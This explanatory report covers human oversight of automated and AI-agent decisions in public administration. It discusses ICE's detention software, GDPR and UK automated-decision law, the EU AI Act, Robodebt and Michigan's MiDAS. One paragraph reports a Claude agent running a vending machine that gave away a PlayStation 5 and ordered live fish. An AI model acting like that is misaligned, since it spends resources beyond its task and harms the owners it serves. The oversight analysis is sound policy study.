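The software cannot explain the whole drop. If New York had followed Hausman's estimate, the combined rate would have halved from 29% to about 15%, but it fell to about 2%. Local managers, other instructions or a different mix of arrests must account for the rest. Judging by the last row, reminding officers of their right to disagree also seems to have had little effect. According to the settlement, the program's limit, which Trump introduced, was still in place more than a year after his first term ended.

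On 7 August 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered both sides to develop a compliance plan. The order extends the monitoring by one day for every day that ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. Anne Venhuizen, one of the detainees' lawyers, told City Limits that it was unclear what compliance would look like.

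The law on these cases requires an individual decision, and ICE's own lawyers accepted that a blanket policy against release would conflict with it. The democratic argument for what ICE did is that voters elect a president partly to set detention policy, and that officers would defeat that purpose if they overrode the policy whenever they disliked it. Hausman suggests that agencies should be as open about policy changes made through software as about any others. ICE announced its change internally, and outsiders learned of it only later.

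### Units with a veto but no continuing role

In many public bodies, other units can block a system owner's plans. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* draws on interviews with six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). In these agencies, separate units or individual officers handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they have considerable authority, including the power to veto a project.

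Project teams consult the units that approve systems when they start something new, process a new kind of data, move from a trial to an internal prototype or add a feature. Once these units have approved a system, they seldom supervise it afterwards. The interviewees often described the relationship as adversarial, and some said that teams censored themselves or reduced a project's scope before showing it to these units. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their agency that dealt specifically with AI and had formal authority over it.

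A change like ICE's might pass through such a system unnoticed because it added no feature and used no new data. A reworded instruction in the housing office might also go unnoticed. If policy staff replaced "usual income" with "current income", thousands of awards could change, even though the agent would still read the same records with the same permissions.

Agents also act too often for a central unit to discuss each event. The researchers therefore want the departments that use an agent to take over much of its supervision, while keeping some central control. This is reasonable because those departments know the work, but their staff already have heavy workloads and tend to see supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams, where the specialists joined the project from the start, reported better results.

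Six interviews can show that this gap exists in some agencies but not how common it is. All six officials came from one country and had enrolled in a course on AI that the lead researcher coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. They described how their agencies govern digital projects in general, and the conclusions about AI agents are the researchers' own.

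### Why switching off can be hard

Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions. Someone has to find and take over the applications it left unfinished, such as those where tenants are about to send documents that nobody is now expecting.

Other agencies may depend on the system's output, as they do on the Dutch tax authority's income figures. If the authority stopped its system when those agencies needed new figures, they would have to use old ones or delay their own decisions.

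The agency may also have too few people left to do the work. Suppose the larger agency switches off its agent and a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide an application from scratch. Its seven reviewers, working 140 hours a month each, can decide 1,960 cases a month, so about 98,000 people wait. The agency would need 357 full-time staff to keep up. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how slowly agencies grow in an emergency. During the pandemic, American unemployment offices received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42% in a year. A minister who expects a backlog like this may leave a faulty agent running because switching it off looks worse.

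If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can also retire the version that the agency tested and offer only a newer one, which may handle some applications differently. The agency must then accept the update or stop using the agent, unless its contract guarantees access to the old version for long enough to test the new one.

Agencies sometimes withdraw a system. Sally Ho and Garance Burke reported for the Associated Press in June 2022 that Oregon's child welfare agency would stop using a screening algorithm inspired by Allegheny County's tool. The agency wanted to reduce racial disparities in investigations, and its hotline workers would use a structured set of questions instead. Poland's job centres had similarly kept their questionnaire after profiling ended. In both places the software had only advised people who still handled every case, so the agencies still had staff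 who could do the work without it. An agency that lets an AI agent decide most cases alone would find it much harder to withdraw the system.

The agency could prepare for a shutdown by having caseworkers decide 2% of applications without the agent. In the example, that is 2,000 cases a month, which would take 1,000 hours and require seven more people. These caseworkers would stay in practice and could train others, and the agency could compare their decisions with the agent's. The agency could also build switches that stop only part of the system. If the agent wrongly refuses applications, the system owner could stop the refusals and let the awards continue.

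### Who approves the version for machines

Some governments now prepare rules for machines to apply, as in Abu Dhabi's 2026 project with OpenAI. A rule that a machine applies exists in two versions, the legal text and the code or instructions. A parliament or a minister approves the legal text, but it is often unclear who approves the code or instructions, even though that is the version applied to people.

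Part of ICE's program determined whether the law made a person's detention mandatory. Evans and Koulish found that it wrongly classified people as subject to mandatory detention if their deportation charges related to domestic violence or protection orders, although Congress had left those charges out of the statute. ICE then notified these people that they were not eligible for a review of their detention, which discouraged them from using the procedure that could have corrected the error. Immigration judges could not see the program's result.

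With a language model, there may be no separate written version of the rules for anyone to approve. Ho and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. A lawyer cannot approve rules that nobody has written down, and can only test how the system behaves.

Where a written version exists, the official responsible for the legal rule could sign it, test it on cases that tribunals have already decided and publish it. The agency could also state that the legal text prevails if the two conflict. In the housing office, the encoded rule might define usual income as the median monthly income over the last six months. The warehouse worker's median is €1,400, which gives the correct award of €480. A tenant who disagrees with the definition can at least see it.

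### Changing the rule or reviewing the case

A system owner can test a change before it affects anyone, unlike a caseworker correcting a single award. The larger agency could run the old and new instructions on 5,000 past applications and compare the results. If 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly decisions contain the income error, the sample should contain about 50 such errors, enough to see whether the new wording works. The owner also makes the change once and deliberately, so it is easier to establish who is responsible.

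But the test can miss unusual cases. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 applications has about a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 5,000, yet it affects ten households a month. For example, a hotel worker might earn €2,000 in each of six summer months and €800 in each winter month, and apply in October with a rent of €900. The median income of the last six months is €2,000, so the award is €300. Averaging over the whole year would give an income of €1,400 and an award of €480. The rule that fixed the warehouse worker's award leaves the hotel worker €180 short, and someone would have to read the file to notice.

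A system can also pass its tests in one place and fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine and lost money. The results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO". The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

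Owners may also skip the tests. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind ICE's risk factors and their weights, but received no document showing where the factors and weights came from.

Changing the rule is far better for an error that recurs, while reviewing individual cases is better for a rare one. Case review can also show the owner which errors recur, if the owner checks whether the reviewers were right. In 2014 ICE learned from its supervisors' overrides, but it treated their habits as the standard and made the program more severe towards people with minor criminal records.

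### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues want to make testing a legal duty. In the United States, due process requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away something the law protects, such as a benefit. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would help, and the cost to the government.

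The second of these requires knowing the system's error rate, which an agency cannot know if it has never evaluated the system. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. They add that lawsuits by a few individuals cannot ensure fairness in systems that decide so many cases so quickly. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. An official who had checked 20 of them at random could have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes.

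The evaluation has to cover people and machines together. In the larger agency, review reduces the agent's monthly errors only from 4,000 to 3,820, because reviewers also change some correct decisions. If caseworkers without the agent would make 6,000 errors a month, the agency has good reason to keep the agent but also to rethink the review, which removes less than 5% of the errors. A test of the agent alone would support keeping it but would not show how little the review helps.

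Ho and colleagues cite the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, as proof that a large agency with limited resources can do this. It has evaluated its telephone help lines as it gradually added machine assistance. But answering a taxpayer's question is simpler than deciding a benefit claim, and smaller agencies may lack the experts to establish the right answer. The proposal is also an argument about how American courts should read existing law, so agencies elsewhere would need a different legal basis.

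Evaluation cannot replace an individual's right to contest a decision, because the hotel worker is still missing €180 even if the system's error rate is low. Evaluation also works badly where the system's decisions make its mistakes hard to detect. A benefits office can reopen an old file and recalculate the award, but ICE cannot observe whether a person it detained would have appeared in court if released. The fewer people ICE releases, the less it can learn about whom it detained needlessly.

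## What the law demands of a human reviewer

A housing office has legal as well as practical reasons to have a caseworker review its AI agent's decisions. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom places extra duties on organisations that let a machine decide alone. Those duties don't apply when a human genuinely makes the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out when a reviewer meets that standard.

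Suppose the caseworker now approves 200 letters in a seven-hour day, an average of 2.1 minutes each. Spending 6 minutes on every file would take 20 hours. Whether this caseworker legally counts as the person who decides depends on which law applies.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar extent. Refusing or reducing a housing benefit has legal effects. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if it needs the decision for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises it.

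In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, read this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An authorising law must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. If an office's agent decided alone without such a law, the office would break the GDPR with every letter it sent, whether or not tenants complained.

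Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations can avoid it by having a person take a real part in the decision. EU regulators have tried to rule out token reviewers. Their guidance, quoted in an old blog post by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires anyone who reviews an automated decision to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess the data thoroughly. The caseworker has the authority but can't assess the data thoroughly in two minutes per letter.

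The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states omits the change.

### When a score is already the decision

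In *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions. A German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

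The CJEU held that it could:

- The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan.
- SCHUFA calculates this probability automatically.
- Banks draw "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score significantly affects the person.

On this reasoning, a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. The CJEU was concerned that SCHUFA, the agency in the case, could otherwise describe its scoring as mere preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would then owe the customer no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

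Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. The CJEU also did not ask whether the scores were accurate, so an organisation probably can't defend itself by showing that its system is usually right.

In the housing office, the agent's proposed award takes the place of the score. If tenants almost always receive what the agent proposes, the proposal may already be the decision, even though a caseworker clicks "approve". The office could reply that it runs both the agent and the review, so tenants can get an explanation from a single body, which removes one of the CJEU's reasons for treating the score as a decision. The office could also argue that its caseworkers form their own view of each file and simply agree with the agent, but it would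 struggle to prove this when they spend two minutes on each letter.

### What Uber's reviewers had done

A court may also ask what the reviewers did. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of the Uber cases, the drivers had lost access to the app and wanted to know why. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), a case summary, gives the facts that mattered:

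- Uber told the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost a significant amount of income.
- Nobody at Uber had personal contact with them.
- Uber had a Risk team, but the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and only then decided whether to make the block permanent.

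According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court rejected Uber's argument that it had a human in the loop and found that the reviews were only symbolic. It also did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information explaining the decisions. WageIndicator's summary ends with the opposite finding, that the decisions were not solely automated. That was the lower court's view in 2021 and may have been included in the summary by mistake.

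In the other cases, drivers asked about less dramatic decisions. Uber's drivers asked how it matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earning profile and the allocation of journeys. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too. This matters for AI agents because people would not normally think to send a step as small as assigning a single ride to a reviewer.

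In the deactivation case, the court ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the data behind its decisions, a weaker remedy than restoring their accounts. Eurofound reports a further ruling against Uber in October 2023.

The housing office could answer the Amsterdam court's objection with records of how often caseworkers changed an award after talking to the tenant. A caseworker who approves 200 letters a day without phoning anyone would have no such changes to record.

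### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

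The Act does not define "meaningful". When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or circumstances. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement, if Parliament approves. The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if no human being has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A process would meet that standard if a caseworker had a working "change award" button, even if the caseworker never used it.

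The ordinary test demands more. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), lists five criteria:

| What the reviewer should do or have | The caseworker with 200 letters a day |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Yes, because no letter leaves before the click |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, if the payment system does not undo the change |
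| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes, unless a supervisor has to consent |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Only if the office has explained, for example, that the agent may treat one month as typical |
| Take into account the data and factors behind the decision | No, if the caseworker reads only the summary |

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Suppose the caseworker studies 40 of the 200 files for 6 minutes each. This takes four hours and leaves a little over a minute for each of the other 160. The office has made 40 decisions with meaningful human involvement and probably 160 without it. All 200 letters carry the same name, so tenants cannot tell whether their own decision had that involvement.

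Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because it happens long before anyone applies. A system owner may influence awards far more than any caseworker does, but under the draft guidance that influence does not make an automated decision a human one.

The draft also excludes systems that only apply a simple rule that a person has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. Subtracting 30% of a given income from the rent looks like such a rule. Working out someone's usual income involves evaluating their circumstances, so an agent that does this is more likely to be making a decision in the legal sense.

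In the United Kingdom, the 160 hurried approvals are not automatically unlawful, but the office has to tell those tenants about the automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the office a month to act on a request, and two more months if the request is complex. If the decision uses health data, such as a medical certificate, the office also needs either the tenant's explicit consent, or both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest.

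An office that overstates its caseworker's role therefore deprives tenants of these safeguards. It may do so in good faith. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking. It also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support". The survey relies on self-reporting and covers all uses of AI, many of which don't involve decisions about people.

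The new list of five criteria includes neither workload nor fear of blame, but it is explicitly not exhaustive, so a court could still consider these pressures. In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers should be confident they would not be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for the public sector with the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that review should be timely and competent, and that other laws may require human review where the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply.

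The guidance has been out for consultation since 31 March 2026 and will feed into a statutory code of practice. A new body, the Information Commission, took over from the ICO on 30 September. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked companies for evidence on AI agents by that date. The five criteria are therefore a good indication of the regulator's view, but they are not settled law.

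### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on organisations for high-risk uses of AI, even when a human reviewer takes the final decision. Those uses include evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing or reclaiming such benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare an assessment, but never those that profile people. Estimating a tenant's usual income from their records probably counts as profiling, so the housing agent would be a high-risk system.

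Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design also has to help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

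A company could probably satisfy most of Article 14 with a clear screen, good instructions, a working stop function and a warning about automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with personnel and banking professionals suggests that such a warning may achieve little. Whether the housing office satisfies Article 26 depends on what "support" means. If support includes enough time, 2.1 minutes a letter is hard to defend, but the Act sets no minimum time. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two qualified people normally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

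None of this binds the housing office yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The housing agent is stand-alone, so the earlier date applies. The Council of the EU approved the delay on 29 June 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

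Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the rules will suit agents even then. They argue that the Act assumes a system whose limits are clear at deployment and whose risks stay fairly stable, while an agent adapts its actions to what it finds. They also consider the oversight provisions a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without human involvement.

### The American budget office's memorandum

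In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum treats a use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Such decisions include those about access to housing and government services. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a federal housing office could not avoid the rules just by having a caseworker review the output.

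For each high-impact use, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by a decision access to human review and a chance to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and were supposed to stop using systems that did not comply after that. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations.

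A further memorandum in December 2025, M-26-04, covered buying language models, mainly their truthfulness and political neutrality. It did not revise the practices for high-impact AI.

M-25-21 does not specify how much of a file a reviewer must read, so an agency could count the caseworker with 200 letters as oversight. Testing the agent before deployment might still reveal that it mishandles overdue wages, which a rule about reviewers alone would not do. Both memoranda bind federal agencies, but state and local offices handle much of the daily benefits work.

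### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, objects to the approach behind many of these rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. The argument proceeds in four steps:

1. Policies on government algorithms rely heavily on human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that a person has the final say, and some require the person's involvement to be meaningful.
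2. People are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often cannot judge how reliable an algorithm is.
3. The policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer criticism of the system by pointing to the reviewer, and the faults remain.
4. Responsibility shifts from the agency and the vendor, who chose the system, to the frontline staff who operate it.

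The opening premise describes Article 22 and the British rules well. It fits M-25-21 and the AI Act less well, because both also regulate the system itself, for instance by requiring tests.

Hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, so the claim that people cannot do the job is too broad if it covers every reviewer. But those workers had heard the call and could open the original records. The caseworker with two minutes and a summary is much closer to the reviewers Green has in mind.

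The claim that weak reviewers legitimise the systems they oversee is political and harder to test, because an agency might have adopted the same system without promising any review. Still, data protection law gives organisations a clear incentive to have a reviewer, since an organisation with one has fewer duties to people than an organisation without.

Legal liability and public blame can fall on different people or organisations. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a report on AI agents, says that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information, even if they try to blame the agent. A tenant would normally bring a data protection claim against the office, not the caseworker, but the caseworker can still take the public blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

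### Proof before deployment, and the replies

Green would still have people oversee decisions, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

To meet this standard, the housing office could spend several weeks secretly planting 100 files with known errors among the 200 letters that caseworkers process each day, and hold back any letters that were still wrong after review. If the caseworkers corrected 12 of the 100, the office would have to publish that figure and explain why a city council should accept it. It might also find that they corrected 60 when they had 6 minutes per file. The council could then compare the cost of more staff with the benefit to tenants.

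M-25-21 and the AI Act both require work on the system before deployment, but neither requires an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors when working at their normal pace, and neither gives the public a vote.

Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but draw different conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people in automated processes can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as taking responsibility, treating an applicant with dignity, or slowing a process down. They say policymakers should decide which of these roles they want and design the whole system to support it. On this view, a caseworker who rarely finds mistakes may still be useful, for instance as someone a tenant can talk to, though a caseworker with 200 letters a day has no time for that role either.

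Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2024), agrees that human overseers are unreliable. Laux compares them with officials in a democracy, where constitutions are also designed on the assumption that officials will fail. Elections, courts and duties to give reasons limit the damage officials can do, and Laux wants similar controls on overseers, such as requiring them to justify their choices or to decide together. This would reduce dependence on any one caseworker, but it also takes staff time.

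In practice, Green's standard could protect a bad status quo. If caseworkers make more errors without an agent than with one, the additional errors harm tenants while the office gathers proof and waits for approval. The office could limit this harm by testing the agent on past applications, where its errors affect nobody, and by holding its existing process to the same standard. But a small municipality might lack the staff for such a study.

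Of these positions, Green's demand for evidence seems the most useful for AI agents, even for those who reject the public vote. Several of the legal tests depend on facts that an agency rarely collects, such as how often the outcome for tenants differs from the agent's proposal. An agency that had tested its reviewers could tell a court what they do.

### Many small steps and one approval

Article 22 and the British rules apply to a decision about a person, and most agencies will take this to mean the final letter. But the agent takes many steps before that, such as choosing a record, writing to an employer or deciding what to put in the summary. If it takes 25 steps per application and there are 200 letters a day, a caseworker who tried to check all 5,000 steps would have about five seconds for each.

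The ICO's report on agents warns that the number of actions an agent takes towards a goal could reduce the chance of meaningful human intervention, and that a false statement can spread through the stages of a decision. The error in the warehouse worker's award spread in this way.

The SCHUFA judgment offers a way to apply the law to such steps. The CJEU refused to treat the score as mere preparation because it largely determined what the bank did. By the same reasoning, the agent arguably made a decision when it chose the month, since that choice determined the award. The ICO's draft gives this reading some support, because it defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights.

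If every such conclusion counted, an office would have to involve a person in thousands of trivial choices. A sensible limit would be to count only those where a different choice by the agent could have changed the result for the tenant. Choosing another month, for example, would have changed the award by €180. The order in which the agent opens two attachments would normally make no difference. No court has adopted this test for agents, and an office could apply it only if it knew which alternatives the agent had.

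Records only partly help a reviewer. The ICO's draft recommends that the system keep an audit trail of the key decision points, and that the organisation understand why the system did not prefer any alternatives it considered. The housing agent never considered another month, so its trail would contain no alternative to question. Someone who knows the housing rules has to decide in advance that the choice of income period is a key decision point, and make the agent stop there or at least show the other months.

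The rules are weakest where the agent's steps prevent a decision. If a tenant gives up because the agent allowed only seven days to send payslips, the office may close the file without sending a letter. A court could treat closing the file as a decision, but the tenant would first have to realise that they could challenge it.

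## Correction by appeals, tribunals and courts

The warehouse worker receives a letter awarding €300. If the worker objects, the office must review the file again, and if it refuses to change the award, a tribunal or court can order it to pay €480. Unlike a caseworker, who can correct a file on their own initiative, a tribunal acts only when somebody brings it a case.

A tribunal that raises the worker's award reverses only that decision. The agent still treats one month as typical, so every other tenant it underpays has to win a separate appeal. If somebody challenges the method itself, a court can order the agency to stop using it. The agency can also stop voluntarily after losing a single case, but the Australian government lost hundreds of individual cases and kept using its method.

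### How many refusals come back

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 80 of those win. Appeals then correct 8% of the wrong refusals. A tribunal that decided every appeal correctly would help only 20 more people, whereas doubling the number of appeals would help another 80 at the same success rate.

Figures from American health insurance come close to this. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that older Americans can choose in place of traditional Medicare, and the insurers require approval in advance for many expensive treatments. The health research organisation KFF gives the figures for 2024, the latest year available, in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026):

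| | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Appealed to the insurer | 11.5% of denials | 470,000 |
| Overturned in full or in part | 80.7% of appeals | 380,000 |

Appeals therefore changed about 9.3% of the denials, and some 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed. The figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used a program such as naviHealth's. A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the request because, according to KFF, the original request may have lacked a document.

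The 80% success rate on appeal can't be applied to all denials, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. They have understood the letter, are well enough to respond, and often have a doctor or lawyer who thinks they will win. People with weak cases may not appeal, which pushes the success rate up, but people with strong cases may also give up because they are ill or can't read the letter. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of 2024 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% (if all the unappealed denials were right) to 98% (if all of them were wrong).

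Success rates also vary widely. At Kaiser, patients or their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the appeals, while at Centene they won 95.5%. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. An agency would have to recheck a random sample of unappealed denials to learn how many are wrong.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme later known as Robodebt. The scheme used a fixed calculation, not an AI agent. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme used annual income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year.

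Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lost the job, then claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, and the department demands repayment unless they can prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years ago. The housing agent makes a related mistake when it treats one month's income as typical.

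In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual debts, questioned the legal basis for averaging from 2016, according to a minister's interview published by the Australian Department of Social Services as *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions that explained why the scheme was unlawful. The minister said the tribunal had ruled against averaging at least 424 times. The minister's party had been in opposition at the time and had reason to stress the failure, but the figure comes from the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme.

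The departments could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier or changed the scheme, but did neither. The Royal Commission, as quoted by The Canberra Times, found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". A second-tier appeal would have made the cases public. The government kept the rulings from becoming public by accepting each loss, so other people with debts were unlikely to learn that the tribunal had already rejected the method.

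Even inside the department, knowledge of the rulings spread poorly. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission she had not read the key 2017 ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The department could have assigned someone to read at least the decisions about averaging.

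Two women then went to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero, so the court never ruled on the method, which helped to protect the practice. In November 2019 the government conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt unlawful. The government announced the same month that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, although heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. The announcement came two years and eight months after Carney's first decision and about five years after the lawyers' warning.

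Repayment and compensation took longer. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, in which the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. After the Royal Commission showed how much officials knew, the claimants sought more, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

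The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme: the departments' lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner. It recommended that the tribunal publish its social security decisions, and that the departments have a system for noticing rulings that raise important legal questions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Publishing decisions and having such a system would make these rulings harder to miss. But in 2017 the departments knew of at least some of the rulings and rejected them, so an agency also needs a duty to either appeal such a ruling or follow it in similar cases.

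### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). For almost two years, the system could issue fraud findings against claimants without any official looking at the case. FOX 17 (2016) reported that innocent people received demands for tens of thousands of dollars.

The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later re-examined its findings in stages:

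| | Reviewed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic findings | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| A second group of about 28,000, apparently those with some staff involvement | 14,454 by May 2017 | 47.5% |

If staff took part in the second group, their involvement was associated with half the error rate. But they may have received different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't show how many errors they prevented. Either way, almost half of these findings could not be upheld.

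The main reason was that the agency had averaged claimants' wages over a whole quarter, which it did in 72% of the reversals in the second group, or about 4,900 cases (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight weeks on benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake on a larger scale. Staff who accepted averaging as the agency's normal method had no reason to object to the result.

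The federal Department of Labor later prohibited the method. Michigan then reversed these findings unless the employer could supply week-by-week wage records, which many employers were slow to do. A few of the reversed cases may therefore have been real fraud that the state could no longer prove. The system also often accused people without having all the information it needed, because of a problem with importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

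The claimants were the first to know that the accusations were false, and the people who heard their appeals soon had good evidence of it. In February 2016, the state auditor found that appeals had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). That implies an error rate of 92% among appealed cases, almost the same as the 93% in the later review. The appealed cases turned out to be typical, but nobody could have known this until the state checked the others. Many other people missed the deadline to appeal because the agency's notices were so poor.

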